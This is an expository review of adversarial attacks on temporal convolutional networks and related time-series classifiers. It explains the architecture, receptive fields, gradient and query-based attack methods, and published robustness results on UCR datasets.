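# Adversarial vulnerability of temporal convolutional networks in time-series classification

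## Temporal convolutional networks and adversarial perturbations

A temporal convolutional network (TCN) is a neural network that processes sequences by sliding small filters along the time axis, arranged so that each output depends only on current and earlier inputs. Engineers use TCNs to forecast the next values of a series and to classify whole series, such as heartbeats as normal or abnormal. As with image classifiers, a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can make a TCN give the wrong label.

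Researchers have found several kinds of time-series classifier vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Some attribute this to the length of the input, and others to the convolutional design. Few of the experiments attack a network called a TCN, so how far the results apply to TCNs depends on how a TCN is defined and how it differs from the networks tested.

### Classifying a time series

A time series is an ordered list of T real numbers, and classifying it means assigning it one label from a fixed set. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) define the task in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* as using labelled examples to learn a function that takes a series and returns a probability for every label. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability.

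In *ECG-TCN*, Ingolfsson, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a TCN to classify heartbeats from ECG5000, a public set of 5,000 beats from a long electrocardiogram recording. Every beat is interpolated to the same length, 140 values covering about 0.56 seconds, and has one of five labels: normal, three kinds of premature or ectopic beat, and unclassified. Trained on 500 beats, the network classified 94.2% of the other 4,500 correctly. It has about 15,000 parameters, few enough to run on a wearable device.

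### Building the network

*An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2018) gives the standard description of the architecture. Bai and colleagues used "TCN" as a descriptive term for a family of networks, without claiming to have invented it. Lea and colleagues had used the name in 2017, and the core design is close to the time-delay neural network that Waibel and colleagues proposed for speech recognition in 1989. Bai and colleagues aimed to show that a simple convolutional network could replace recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from one step to the next. They therefore focused on sequence modelling, which produces one output for every time step, so classification needs an extra stage at the end.

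A one-dimensional convolution slides a short list of k weights, called a kernel or filter, along the input one step at a time. At each position, it multiplies k input values by the weights and adds up the products. To compute the output at step t, an ordinary convolution centres the kernel on t and uses values on both sides, while a causal convolution uses only values from step t and earlier.

There are no earlier values to read at the start of the series, so the network puts zeros in front, k − 1 of them for a plain causal convolution. This keeps the output the same length as the input. PyHealth, a library for medical data that reuses the code Bai and colleagues published, gets the same result by padding both ends of the sequence and then trimming the surplus from the right-hand end.

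Causal convolutions on their own have a short reach. With k = 3, one layer covers the current value and the two before it, and each further layer adds only two more steps. The remedy is dilation, a fixed gap between the values that the kernel reads. For an input x, a filter f and a dilation d, the output at step s is

F(s) = Σ f(i) · x(s − d·i), with i running from 0 to k − 1.

When d = 1, this is the plain causal convolution. When k = 3 and d = 4, the sum is f(0)·x(s) + f(1)·x(s − 4) + f(2)·x(s − 8), so three weights span nine time steps. The steps in between still affect the output because lower layers with smaller dilations have already mixed them into the values this layer reads. The dilation doubles at each level (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) so that every input within the receptive field has a path to the output. The zero padding must also grow, to (k − 1)·d.

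The receptive field R is the number of input steps that can influence one output. With k = 3 and dilations 1, 2 and 4, and one convolution at each level, it builds up like this:

- The first level reads steps t, t − 1 and t − 2 of the input, which makes 3 steps.
- The second reads first-level outputs at t, t − 2 and t − 4. The oldest of those reaches back two steps further, to t − 6, which makes 7.
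- The third reads second-level outputs at t, t − 4 and t − 8, and the oldest of those reaches back to t − 14. So R = 15.

Each level adds (k − 1)·d steps, and the dilations 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(n−1) add up to 2^n − 1. For n levels with one convolution each,

R = 1 + (k − 1)(2^n − 1).

The network that Bai and colleagues tested has two convolutions at each level, both with the same dilation, which doubles the added reach:

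R = 1 + 2(k − 1)(2^n − 1).

For k = 3 and three levels, this gives 29, while the first formula gives 15. The two formulas are easy to confuse, partly because most TCN diagrams, including the one in the original paper, show one convolution per level. The documentation of *Keras TCN*, a popular implementation on PyPI, notes that its pictures omit the factor of 2. *Seasonal and Quantum-inspired Models for Neutron Monitor Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives the single-convolution formula for a stack of residual blocks but describes each block as typically containing two convolutions. Anyone comparing robustness across receptive fields should recompute R from the kernel size and the number of layers.

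The heartbeat network uses k = 11 and three levels, so R = 1 + 2 · 10 · 7 = 141, one step more than the length of a beat.

Each level of the network is a residual block. Inside it, the signal passes through a dilated causal convolution, then a rectified linear unit (which replaces negative numbers with zero), then dropout, and then through the same three operations once more. Bai and colleagues apply weight normalisation to the filters, a way of learning each filter's length separately from its direction that steadies training. Their dropout is the "spatial" kind: at each training step it sets whole channels to zero at random, a channel being the output of one filter over all time steps. Finally the block adds its own input to the result,

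o = Activation(x + G(x)),

where G stands for everything the two convolutional layers do. The block therefore only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes deep stacks easier to train. If x and G(x) have different numbers of channels, a convolution with a kernel of length 1 brings x to the right width.

Later designs vary in these details. The heartbeat network uses batch normalisation (rescaling by statistics of the training batches) instead of weight normalisation, and ordinary dropout instead of spatial dropout. Dropout is normally switched off after training, so an attacker is usually working with a fixed function whose gradients are easy to compute.

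One of the original experiments, a classification task, shows how much dilation enlarges the receptive field. Sequential MNIST presents each image of a handwritten digit one pixel at a time, as a series of 784 values. Bai and colleagues report 99.0% accuracy for the TCN, against 87.2% for an LSTM and 96.2% for a GRU, two standard recurrent networks of about the same size. One of their settings for this task, k = 7 with eight blocks, gives a receptive field R of 3,061 steps, almost four times the length of the series. Undilated convolutions with the same kernel size would need 131 layers to cover the 784 steps.

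### From one output per step to one label

A TCN produces a feature vector at every time step, but a classifier needs a single vector for the whole series. The read-out is the rule that reduces the per-step vectors to one, and two choices are common.

The first way to get a label from a TCN's output is to use the last time step and discard the rest. Ingolfsson, Hersche and colleagues (2020) do this in *EEG-TCNet*, a network that identifies imagined movements from brain recordings. Earlier layers shrink 1,125 samples to 17 time steps, and the TCN part then has kernel size k = 4 and two blocks, which gives a receptive field of R = 19. They required R to be at least 17 so that the last output could draw on all the steps, since a label read from the last step depends only on the final R steps of the TCN's input.

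A TCN's receptive field can unintentionally be shorter than its input. The usage example in PyHealth's code passes a series of 128 steps to a TCN layer with default settings. Those defaults assume series of at most 20 steps and produce four blocks with kernel size k = 2, which gives a receptive field of R = 31 steps. The last output therefore doesn't depend on the first 97 steps. A classifier that uses only this output would be perfectly robust to changes in those steps, but only because it ignores them.

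The alternative is to average the features over time, as the TCN classifier does in Docs.rs' *tsai_models 0.1.2*, a software package for time series. With averaging, every input value contributes to the decision, however short the receptive field, but no single output can combine two events that are R or more steps apart. For instance, with k = 3 and three blocks, R is 29, so two events 40 steps apart cannot affect the same output.

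The choice of read-out also affects how much an attacker can achieve by altering a given value. Altering only the final value of a series changes one output, which is one of T outputs under averaging but the only one used under a last-step read-out. Some input steps also have many more paths through the network to the output than others, which matters for the argument about input length.

### Similar networks that are not TCNs

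Most published attacks on convolutional time-series classifiers target one of three other networks.

The fully convolutional network (FCN) stacks ordinary convolutions. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) explains that each one reads a window centred on step t, half of it in the future, so the network is not causal. The residual network (ResNet) for time series adds shortcut connections to the same kind of layer. The version that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked has nine convolutional layers in three groups, each with filters of length 8, 5 and 3, and averages over time at the end. It has no dilation, and its receptive field is 1 + 3 · (7 + 4 + 2) = 40 steps, less than a third of a heartbeat in ECG5000.

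Ismail Fawaz (2020) notes in *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification* that adding layers to an undilated network of this sort widens the receptive field only slightly. The third network, introduced in *InceptionTime* (2019), instead uses longer filters to widen its receptive field.

Bai and colleagues describe their TCN as a one-dimensional fully convolutional network (FCN) plus causal convolutions. An attack on an FCN or a ResNet is decent evidence about the features a TCN shares with them, such as filters that repeat along the series and, often, averaging at the end, but not about causality or dilation, which those networks lack. Two of the early attack studies have this limitation. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked a ResNet, and *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) covers an FCN, a fully connected network and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

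The label "TCN" can also be misleading because it is sometimes applied to networks that are not causal. For example, the PyPI implementation has a padding option that turns off causality, and its documentation calls the result a "non-causal TCN". Below, "TCN" refers only to causal networks.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err. If X is the original series and X′ is the altered one, the perturbation is δ = X′ − X. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues call X′ an adversarial example if the classifier labels it differently from X and the size of δ, by some chosen norm, is at most ε, the perturbation budget. In their example, a network correctly labels a spectrograph of coffee beans as Robusta, but after a small perturbation it labels the sample as the more valuable Arabica.

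Most attacks measure the size of a perturbation δ with one of two norms. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change at any single step, so a limit of ε lets the attacker change every value by up to ε in either direction. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits their combined size, and the attacker can spread the changes across the series or concentrate them in one place.

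For the 140-step heartbeat, a shift of 0.1 at every step has a maximum norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 0.1 · √140, or about 1.18. A single spike of height 1.18 has the same Euclidean norm but exceeds a maximum-norm budget of 0.1. Results under one norm therefore do not convert directly into results under the other, and the conversion factor √T grows with the series length T.

With this definition, an experimenter can fix ε and count how many labels change, which gives an accuracy, or look for the smallest δ that changes the label of each series, which gives a distance per example. Most of the time-series work discussed below fixes ε.

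The meaning of ε = 0.1 depends on the units of the data. Many time-series datasets are z-normalised, meaning that each series has been shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For these, ε = 0.1 allows a change of up to a tenth of the series' original standard deviation at every time step. If a heartbeat recording had a standard deviation of 0.2 millivolts before normalisation, the attacker could change each reading by up to 0.02 millivolts.

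Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and say they chose it heuristically, following similar work on images. The value has a different meaning for images, where it is a tenth of the full range from black to white if pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

Scaling methods also vary. The brain-recording network described above optionally standardises each channel using that channel's mean and variance over the training set. An ε of 0.1 would then be a tenth of the channel's standard deviation across the training set, and a larger share of the signal in an unusually quiet recording.

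Attacks also differ in what the attacker has access to. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how much the classifier's loss (its training measure of error) would change if each of the 140 values changed slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) both turn those gradients into a perturbation, FGSM in one step and PGD in many. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor gradients. One common black-box method computes the perturbation on a substitute model and relies on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one network to fool another. For a TCN with a last-step read-out, the white-box gradient is exactly zero for every value before the start of the receptive field, so a gradient attack doesn't change those values.

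Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test series that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. Robust accuracy means little without the attack budget, because it can fall sharply as the budget grows. In image classification, for example, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) reports a clean accuracy of 95.09% for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Under PGD, accuracy falls to 57.86% with a budget of 1/255 of the pixel range, 8.94% at 2/255, and zero at 8/255. When trained on images attacked at 8/255, the same network keeps 43.10% accuracy at that budget, but its clean accuracy drops to 84.07%.

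Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack. PGD can miss a harmful change that exists within the budget, so the measured value is an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack. This value can be far too high when the gradients are a poor guide to harmful changes, a problem known as gradient masking.

The paper by Hou and Liu can also mislead anyone searching the literature, because they use "TCN" to abbreviate their own method, Threat Conditional Network, which is a defence for image classifiers. *A Tensor-based Convolutional Neural Network for Small Dataset Classification* (2023) uses the similar abbreviation "TCNN" and reports that, on images, such networks withstand white-box attacks better than ordinary convolutional networks do. A search for "TCN" and "adversarial robustness" can return both papers, but neither contains evidence about causal, dilated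 convolutions.

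## Carrying attacks from images over to time series

Most attacks on time-series classifiers began as attacks on image classifiers. An image attack treats the picture as a list of numbers and uses gradients to compute a change to each one. A time series is also a list of numbers, so the same code runs on it with small changes. But sensor readings, unlike pixels, often have no fixed range, and the values of a series arrive in order, so an attacker may have to alter the early ones before the later ones exist.

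### The attack as an optimisation problem

Take a classifier with loss J, a series X with values x_1 to x_T, and its label y. An attacker with a fixed budget looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise J(X + δ, y), subject to |δ_t| ≤ ε for every step t.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues instead write down the search for the smallest change:

minimise ‖X′ − X‖, subject to label(X′) ≠ label(X).

The name "box-constrained" for this problem comes from image work, where every pixel must stay between black and white. A normalised time series has no such built-in bounds. Physical limits may still apply (a kettle can't draw negative power), but the attacker has to add them explicitly.

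A deep network's loss is too irregular for anyone to solve either problem exactly, so practical attacks rely on an approximation. For small changes,

J(X + δ, y) ≈ J(X, y) + g_1·δ_1 + … + g_T·δ_T,

where g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to x_t. The attacker can maximise each term separately, by setting δ_t to +ε where g_t is positive and to −ε where it is negative. The loss then rises by about ε · (|g_1| + … + |g_T|). That sum has one term per time step, which is where the argument about input length starts.

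### FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD

FGSM makes exactly this move, once:

X′ = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y)).

A five-value example shows the arithmetic. Let X = (0.5, 1.5, 0, −1.5, −0.5), which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ε = 0.1. Suppose the network has two labels, and its score for the right one is ahead by 0.35. Suppose also that raising each value by one unit would close this gap at the rates (0.8, −0.3, 0.05, −1.2, 0.4). With two labels, the loss rises wherever the gap closes, so the signs of the gradient are (+, −, +, −, +). FGSM adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and produces

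X′ = (0.6, 1.4, 0.1, −1.6, −0.4).

The third value moves as far as the fourth, although the fourth has 24 times the effect. By the linear estimate, the gap narrows by 0.1 · (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.05 + 1.2 + 0.4) = 0.275. This is less than 0.35, so the label would not change if the network were linear. The attacker would need ε of about 0.127 to change it.

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

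X′_new = clip(X′ + α · sign(∇J(X′, y))).

Here "clip" moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of that range. PGD uses the same step when the budget limits each value separately. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and it also works with other norms. Under a Euclidean limit, for example, the projection scales down the whole perturbation when its norm exceeds the limit.

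To see the clipping, continue the example with α = 0.04. Say that after two steps the perturbation is (0.08, −0.08, 0, −0.08, 0.08). The third entry is back at zero because its gradient changed sign between the two steps. At the third step the signs are (+, −, −, −, −), so the attack adds (0.04, −0.04, −0.04, −0.04, −0.04) and gets (0.12, −0.12, −0.04, −0.12, 0.04). Three entries are over budget. Clipping leaves (0.1, −0.1, −0.04, −0.1, 0.04), and the altered series is

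X′ = (0.6, 1.4, −0.04, −1.6, −0.46).

Unlike FGSM, PGD reversed the third value and partly undid the change to the fifth, because the gradient near the altered series differs from the gradient at X.

Very little in these rules is specific to time. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) criticises earlier work for applying FGSM, BIM and PGD without considering what distinguishes time series. For example, if the classifier's software normalises each incoming series, it undoes part of the attack. A uniform shift of 0.1 would vanish, because normalisation subtracts the mean. The FGSM change above raises the mean by only 0.02, so nearly all of it would survive. A sign attack can also produce a jagged line, which may stand out on a smooth signal.

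Later versions mostly adjust the step. *ReLATE+* (2025) describes one that adds momentum to get past poor local optima, and another, AutoPGD, that changes the step size during the attack. *GENADA* (2026), which proposes a generative attack on time series, reports that FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD are still the standard gradient baselines.

### DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner

Two other image attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label, measured by the Euclidean norm. DeepFool treats the network as linear and jumps straight to the boundary between two labels. If m is the current label's lead in score and g lists the rates at which the lead closes, the step is

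δ = m · g / ‖g‖₂².

With more than two labels, DeepFool does this calculation for each of the other labels and moves the series towards the nearest boundary. It repeats this until the label changes, adding a slight overshoot so that the series ends up past the boundary.

In the five-value example, m = 0.35 and ‖g‖₂² = 2.33, so δ is about 0.15 · g, or (0.12, −0.045, 0.0075, −0.18, 0.06). Its Euclidean norm is 0.23, almost the same as the FGSM perturbation's 0.22. Unlike FGSM, DeepFool closes the whole gap, because it makes its largest changes to the values that affect the gap most. However, it changes two values by more than 0.1, which would exceed a per-step budget of that size.

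The Carlini–Wagner attack turns both aims, a small change and a wrong label, into one quantity to minimise:

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(X + δ), 0).

The attacker runs gradient descent on δ. While the correct label still scores highest, the second term pushes the series towards the decision boundary. Once the label has changed, that term is zero, and minimizing the first term shrinks the perturbation again. The image version also expresses each pixel through a function whose output stays within the permitted range, but an unbounded series doesn't need this step.

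If the constant c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the perturbation is larger than necessary. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, 2019) notes that searching for c takes many iterations, which makes robustness tests slow.

For time series, both attacks give a Euclidean distance. Dividing it by √T, where T is the series length, allows comparison between datasets of different lengths. The broad time-series studies below used neither attack.

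### The first broad test

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained the undilated ResNet described earlier on each of the 85 datasets in the 2015 UCR archive. They then attacked the test series with FGSM and BIM at ε = 0.1, using an image-attack library's default number and size of steps for BIM. They also fed the altered series to a separately trained FCN to measure how well the attacks transferred.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report that FGSM reduced the ResNet's accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%, but they don't say whether these are relative reductions or percentage points. The accuracies they released for each dataset show that they are percentage points. Average accuracy falls from 83.2% to 40.0% under FGSM, a drop of 43.2 points, and to 27.3% under BIM, a drop of 55.9 points, so the printed 56.89 looks like an error. In relative terms, accuracy fell by about 52% under FGSM and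 67% under BIM.

| Dataset | ResNet, unaltered | ResNet, FGSM | ResNet, BIM | FCN, unaltered | FCN, FGSM transfer | FCN, BIM transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 85 | 83.2 | 40.0 | 27.3 | 81.4 | 43.2 | 38.5 |
| TwoLeadECG | 100.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 100.0 | 13.0 | 5.2 |
| FordA (engine noise) | 91.8 | 33.9 | 21.6 | 90.1 | 59.6 | 57.3 |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 93.5 | 76.1 | 36.4 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 88.0 |
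| Two_Patterns (simulated) | 100.0 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 82.6 |

Results vary widely around these averages. BIM reduces accuracy to almost nothing on TwoLeadECG but barely affects it on Two_Patterns with the same budget. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues noticed that three of the six datasets hardest to attack were simulated, and suggested that series designed to match human intuition differ too much for an imperceptible change to make one look like another. Short series were also harder to attack, and later work treated length as an explanation in its own right.

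On FordA, BIM drove accuracy almost to zero as ε grew, but FGSM became less effective at high values of ε. FGSM uses a linear estimate of the loss that holds only near the original series, so a single long step can overshoot the region where the predicted label is wrong.

The attacks transferred strongly on average. The FCN lost 38.2 points to FGSM perturbations computed on the ResNet, and 42.9 to BIM perturbations. But BIM lost more of its effect in transfer than FGSM did, and on ECG5000 it lost nearly all of it. BIM is iterative and seems to fit its perturbations more closely to the network they are computed on. The two networks also have the same filter lengths and read-out and were trained on the same series, so the result is weaker evidence about transfer to a TCN.

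On one dataset, DiatomSizeReduction, FGSM raised accuracy from 30.1% to 46.7%. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues didn't use the test labels, so the attack pushed each series away from the class the network had predicted. When that prediction was wrong, the attack could change it to the correct class.

Rathore, Basak and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series*, attacked the same trained ResNets on the 54 datasets with more than two labels, again at ε = 0.1. Their attacks pushed predictions away from the true label, and their BIM took ten steps of ε/2. Average accuracy under BIM on those datasets was 24.6% in the first study and 16.0% in theirs. On RefrigerationDevices, it was 30.1% and 1.9%, respectively. Because the networks and budget were the same, the whole difference comes from how the researchers ran the attack.

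Rathore and colleagues also tried targeted attacks, which succeed only if the network gives the wrong label the attacker chose. On average across the datasets, FGSM succeeded in 24% of attempts and BIM in 56%.

### Training a generator through a surrogate

Some attackers have no gradients to follow, because they can't see the weights or because the classifier isn't a neural network at all. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* deals with both cases by training two further networks. The first, a "student", learns to copy the target's answers, a technique called distillation. The second is a generator that receives a series together with the student's gradient and outputs an altered series. Its training loss has two parts,

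β · (distance from the original) + (failure to produce the target label),

and the researchers tried five values of β, from 0.1 down to 0.00001. In the black-box setting the student sees only the labels that the target gives, without probabilities. Training uses half of each dataset's test series, which the target network never saw in its own training, and the other half shows whether the generator works on new series. Once trained, it needs a single pass per series, so a small portable device could run it.

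On 42 UCR datasets of sensor and medical signals, the white-box version, which trains the generator directly on the FCN, produced about 12,500 adversarial series, and the black-box version produced about 4,300. The black-box attack also fooled a nearest-neighbour classifier about 6,500 times, so having no gradients did not protect that classifier.

These counts need careful reading because they depend a good deal on the target label, and because the generator has no hard limit on how much it can change a series. On the Trace dataset, the white-box attack on the FCN found 1 adversarial series with one target label and 37 with another. An FGSM attack at ε = 0.1 has a mean squared change of at most 0.01, while the generator's was between about 0.05 and 0.2 on most of the datasets here. On Wafer, which supplied 2,805 of the white-box successes, it was 0.42. For a series with a standard deviation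 of 1, that is a typical change of 0.65 at every step, which is hard to call small. The StarLightCurves result is more convincing, with 899 successes at a mean squared change of 0.002.

### Estimating gradients from queries

An attacker who can see the model's scores can also estimate gradients by raising each value slightly in turn and querying the model to see how far the score moves. For a series with T steps and M channels, one gradient takes about T · M queries. Other methods need fewer queries because they change all the values at once in random directions, but each estimate is noisy.

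*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the function x_1 · x_2. At the point (1, 3), its gradient is (3, 1). A single test in the direction (1, −1) gives the estimate (2, −2), whose second value has the wrong sign. Averaging this with the estimate from a test in the direction (1, 1), which is (4, 4), gives the correct gradient, but each extra direction requires more queries.

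Their attack, BlackTreeS, saves queries by first finding out which time steps matter:

- It divides the series into four regions, shifts each region slightly, and records how much the score changes.
- It keeps the most influential regions, splits each of them into four, and repeats until the regions are single steps.
- It estimates a separate gradient for each of the 20 or so steps that remain, and alters only those.
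- If the label hasn't changed, it searches again and adds more steps, up to a limit of 100.

For a series of 315 steps and three channels, such a search takes about 330 queries per round, compared with 945 to test every value. Altering few steps also makes the attack harder to notice. Ding and colleagues measured this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal series and flags any it reconstructs badly.

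They attacked five networks with ε = 0.3: two recurrent networks, an ordinary CNN, a self-attention network, and a TCN, against which BlackTreeS succeeded in 60.2% of attempts on the gesture dataset UWave. All the attacks were targeted. Averaged over the five networks, the UWave results were:

| Attack | Access | Success | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | white-box | 25.9% | 68.6% |
| PGD | white-box | 41.6% | 59.8% |
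| Substitute model | black-box | 10.9% | 99.8% |
| AutoZOOM (random directions) | black-box | 52.3% | 91.8% |
| BlackTreeS | black-box | 57.5% | 14.3% |

The tree search accounts for much of this. When Ding and colleagues chose the same number of steps at random, success fell to 27.5% and detection rose to 49.8%.

Oddly, however, an attack with estimated gradients did better than PGD with exact ones. Either the exact gradients were misleading or the PGD baseline was weak. The attacks may also have had different budgets. The stated aim limits the total change to ε, but the printed algorithm clips only each update, so changes could add up over several rounds. The test set had 88 series, so each series counts for more than a percentage point.

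*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) also compares BlackTreeS with PGD, and BlackTreeS has no clear advantage in its results. On one synthetic dataset, PGD succeeded in 84.6% of attempts and BlackTreeS in 74.0%. On another, their success rates were similar, at 50.2% and 51.8%. Random perturbations succeeded in only 1.4% and 2.7% of attempts, so the networks weren't simply sensitive to noise.

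The substitute model did poorly, while Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found strong transfer, but the two attacks had different tasks. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues only had to cause some wrong label, and their attack transferred between two similar networks trained on the same data. Ding and colleagues had to train a copy of the target on its outputs and then force a chosen label. Their substitute did best against the ordinary CNN (33.0%) and worst against a recurrent network (2.3%).

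Other query methods are even simpler. The Boundary Attack starts from a series that the model already misclassifies and moves it gradually towards the original while keeping the wrong label. The Simple Black-box Attack tries one direction at a time and keeps any change that helps. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) adapts this second attack to time series and tests it on large pre-trained models. The directions can be single time steps, low-frequency waves, or wavelets, which are short waves confined to part of the series.

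### Changing a single value

Some image attacks alter only one pixel. *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022) tested the equivalent on a small one-dimensional CNN with two undilated layers. The network took 30 days of changes in Google's share price as input and recommended buying or selling, based on where the price would be two weeks later. For each 30-day window, the white-box attack computed the gradient's sign for every entry, tested all 30 single-entry changes, and kept the one that raised the loss most.

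The single change was $10.4, twice the standard deviation of the daily movements. It reduced the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of how well predictions match outcomes, by about half as much as FGSM did, and had about half the effect on profit in simulated trading. FGSM moved all 30 entries by up to $4.5 each, a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of about $25, compared with $10.4 for the single change. Relative to its size, the single change was therefore roughly as damaging as FGSM.

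The "single value" here is a difference between one day's price and the next, because the network took these differences as its inputs. To alter one difference and leave the rest alone, an attacker would have to shift every later price in the window by the same $10.4. Changing one day's price alters two neighbouring differences, in opposite directions. Many pipelines feed a network differences, averages or other derived quantities, so altering only a few of the network's inputs may require changing many of the original measurements.

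### One perturbation for many series

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each series. A universal perturbation is one fixed list of T numbers that an attacker can add to any series from the same source. Rathore and colleagues build one from the training data, starting with all zeros:

1. Take the next training series. Skip it if the network already gets it wrong, or if FGSM can't fool the network on it.
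2. Add the current universal perturbation. If the network now errs, go on to the next series.
3. Otherwise, find the shortest extra step along the gradient that changes the label, and add it to the universal perturbation.
4. Clip the result to within ε, and continue until it fools the network on 90% of the series or after ten passes through the data.

The attacker needs gradients to build the perturbation but not to use it. On the 54 datasets, the perturbation reduced the ResNet's average accuracy from 80.2% to 42.7%, while FGSM reduced it to 30.6% at the same budget. On one dataset of fetal heart signals, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 3.7%, slightly lower than under FGSM. But on ECG5000 it fell only from 93.5% to 87.5%, and on 9 of the 54 datasets it didn't fall at all. The attack also needed little training data. On the dataset Fish, less than a tenth of the training series was enough to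 make the network misclassify 70% of the test series.

UCR series have a fixed length and often a common starting point, such as the same phase of a heartbeat. This helps a universal perturbation, which has to line up with the features it disturbs. To use one on a continuous signal, an attacker would have to know where the signal will be split into windows for the classifier.

### What an attacker needs in practice

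In these experiments, researchers altered stored time series just before the classifier read them. A real attacker has to make the changes at the sensor, in transmission, or in the stored record, and that location determines which of the methods the attacker can use.

Timing is the main difficulty in attacking a signal at the sensor. An attacker cannot compute an FGSM perturbation while the series is still arriving, because the gradient for the first value depends on all the later values that share its path to the output. This also applies to causal networks, because their final output combines early and late values. The attacker has to predict the rest of the signal or use a universal perturbation prepared in advance, and must also allow for whatever happens to the signal between the sensor and the network, such as interpolation to a fixed length. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues mention roadside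 sensors and vehicle emissions tests as possible targets. In an emissions test, the attacker could be the device's owner or maker, who would have much easier access.

An attacker can avoid the timing problem by intercepting data in transmission. Smart meters typically record electricity use every hour and report to the supplier at least once a day, so someone who controls the link may have a whole day's readings before passing them on. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that a household could use such an attack to hide which appliances it owns. On a dataset of kettles, microwaves and toasters, with 720 readings per series, BIM reduced the ResNet's accuracy from 78.9% to 21.9%.

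An attacker who targets a stored record has the complete series and plenty of time, but needs permission to edit the record or a way to break in. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues give the example of medical records altered to obtain reimbursement. Some people can legitimately change their own records. Ding and colleagues describe a loan applicant who adjusts recent transactions to win approval. The applicant can't change older transactions, but a TCN with a last-step read-out always uses the most recent steps.

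The attacker also needs some access to the model. For a white-box attack on a private trading system, Gallagher and colleagues point to insiders, network breaches and stolen data as ways to get it. Query attacks don't need white-box access, but commercial services often limit the number of queries or charge for each one. In a public market, the attacker also doesn't fully control the series, because other investors' trades can reverse a change in price.

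## The view that input length matters more than architecture

One explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability mainly to the number of inputs rather than the network's architecture. If an attacker can change every input value by ε, each change adds a little to the attack's effect, so the total effect grows with the number of inputs. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for networks at the start of training and tested it on trained image classifiers. They found that vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs, d, almost regardless of architecture. For a series with one channel, d is the length T.

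Their paper covers neither time series nor TCNs. The figures for TCNs below are therefore calculations from their rule, not published results.

### The first-order rule

The argument starts from the linear estimate behind FGSM, by which an attacker can raise the loss by about

ε · (|g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_T|).

A linear score shows how much the choice of signs in a perturbation matters. Suppose a series has 100 steps, each step has a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, and the perturbation changes each step by ε = 0.1 in either direction. An attacker who matches every sign shifts the score by 100 · 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.5. Random signs mostly cancel, so the shift has a standard deviation of only 0.05 · 0.1 · √100 = 0.05. The attacker's shift is therefore √100 = 10 times the typical shift from random noise of the same size.

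Real networks aren't linear, so the rule could fail for perturbations large enough to be useful. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked this by training the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with several defences at many strengths. The share of images whose predicted label an attack could change closely followed the average gradient size for every defence. The relation also held for iterative attacks, which don't rely on a single linear step.

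### Why the sum grows with the square root of the length

The sum has T terms but doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to T, because the weights also depend on T. Standard initialisation gives a neuron with d inputs random weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps its output at about the same scale as its inputs. The sum of absolute weights is then about d · 1/√d = √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they didn't account for the weights shrinking as d grows.

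In the linear example, lengthening the series from 100 steps to 400 halves each weight to 0.025 and doubles the attacker's shift from 0.5 to 400 · 0.025 · 0.1 = 1.0. The standard deviation under random signs stays at 0.05, so a test with random noise would not detect the increase.

For deep networks, the proof follows the paths from one input to the output. Each path adds the product of its weights to the gradient if the rectified linear units along it are active. The proof assumes that these units block half of their inputs, and that the weights are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 2/m for a neuron with m inputs. Products from different paths are then uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up. Each layer multiplies a path's expected square by (2/m) · (1/2) = 1/m.

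That factor 1/m is also the chance of picking one particular input out of m at random. The expected squared gradient at an input therefore equals the probability that a random walk ends there, if the walk starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing among each neuron's inputs with equal probability. A wider network has more possible paths, each less likely, but the walk always ends at some input, so the expected squared gradients add up to 1 however many layers or filters the network has.

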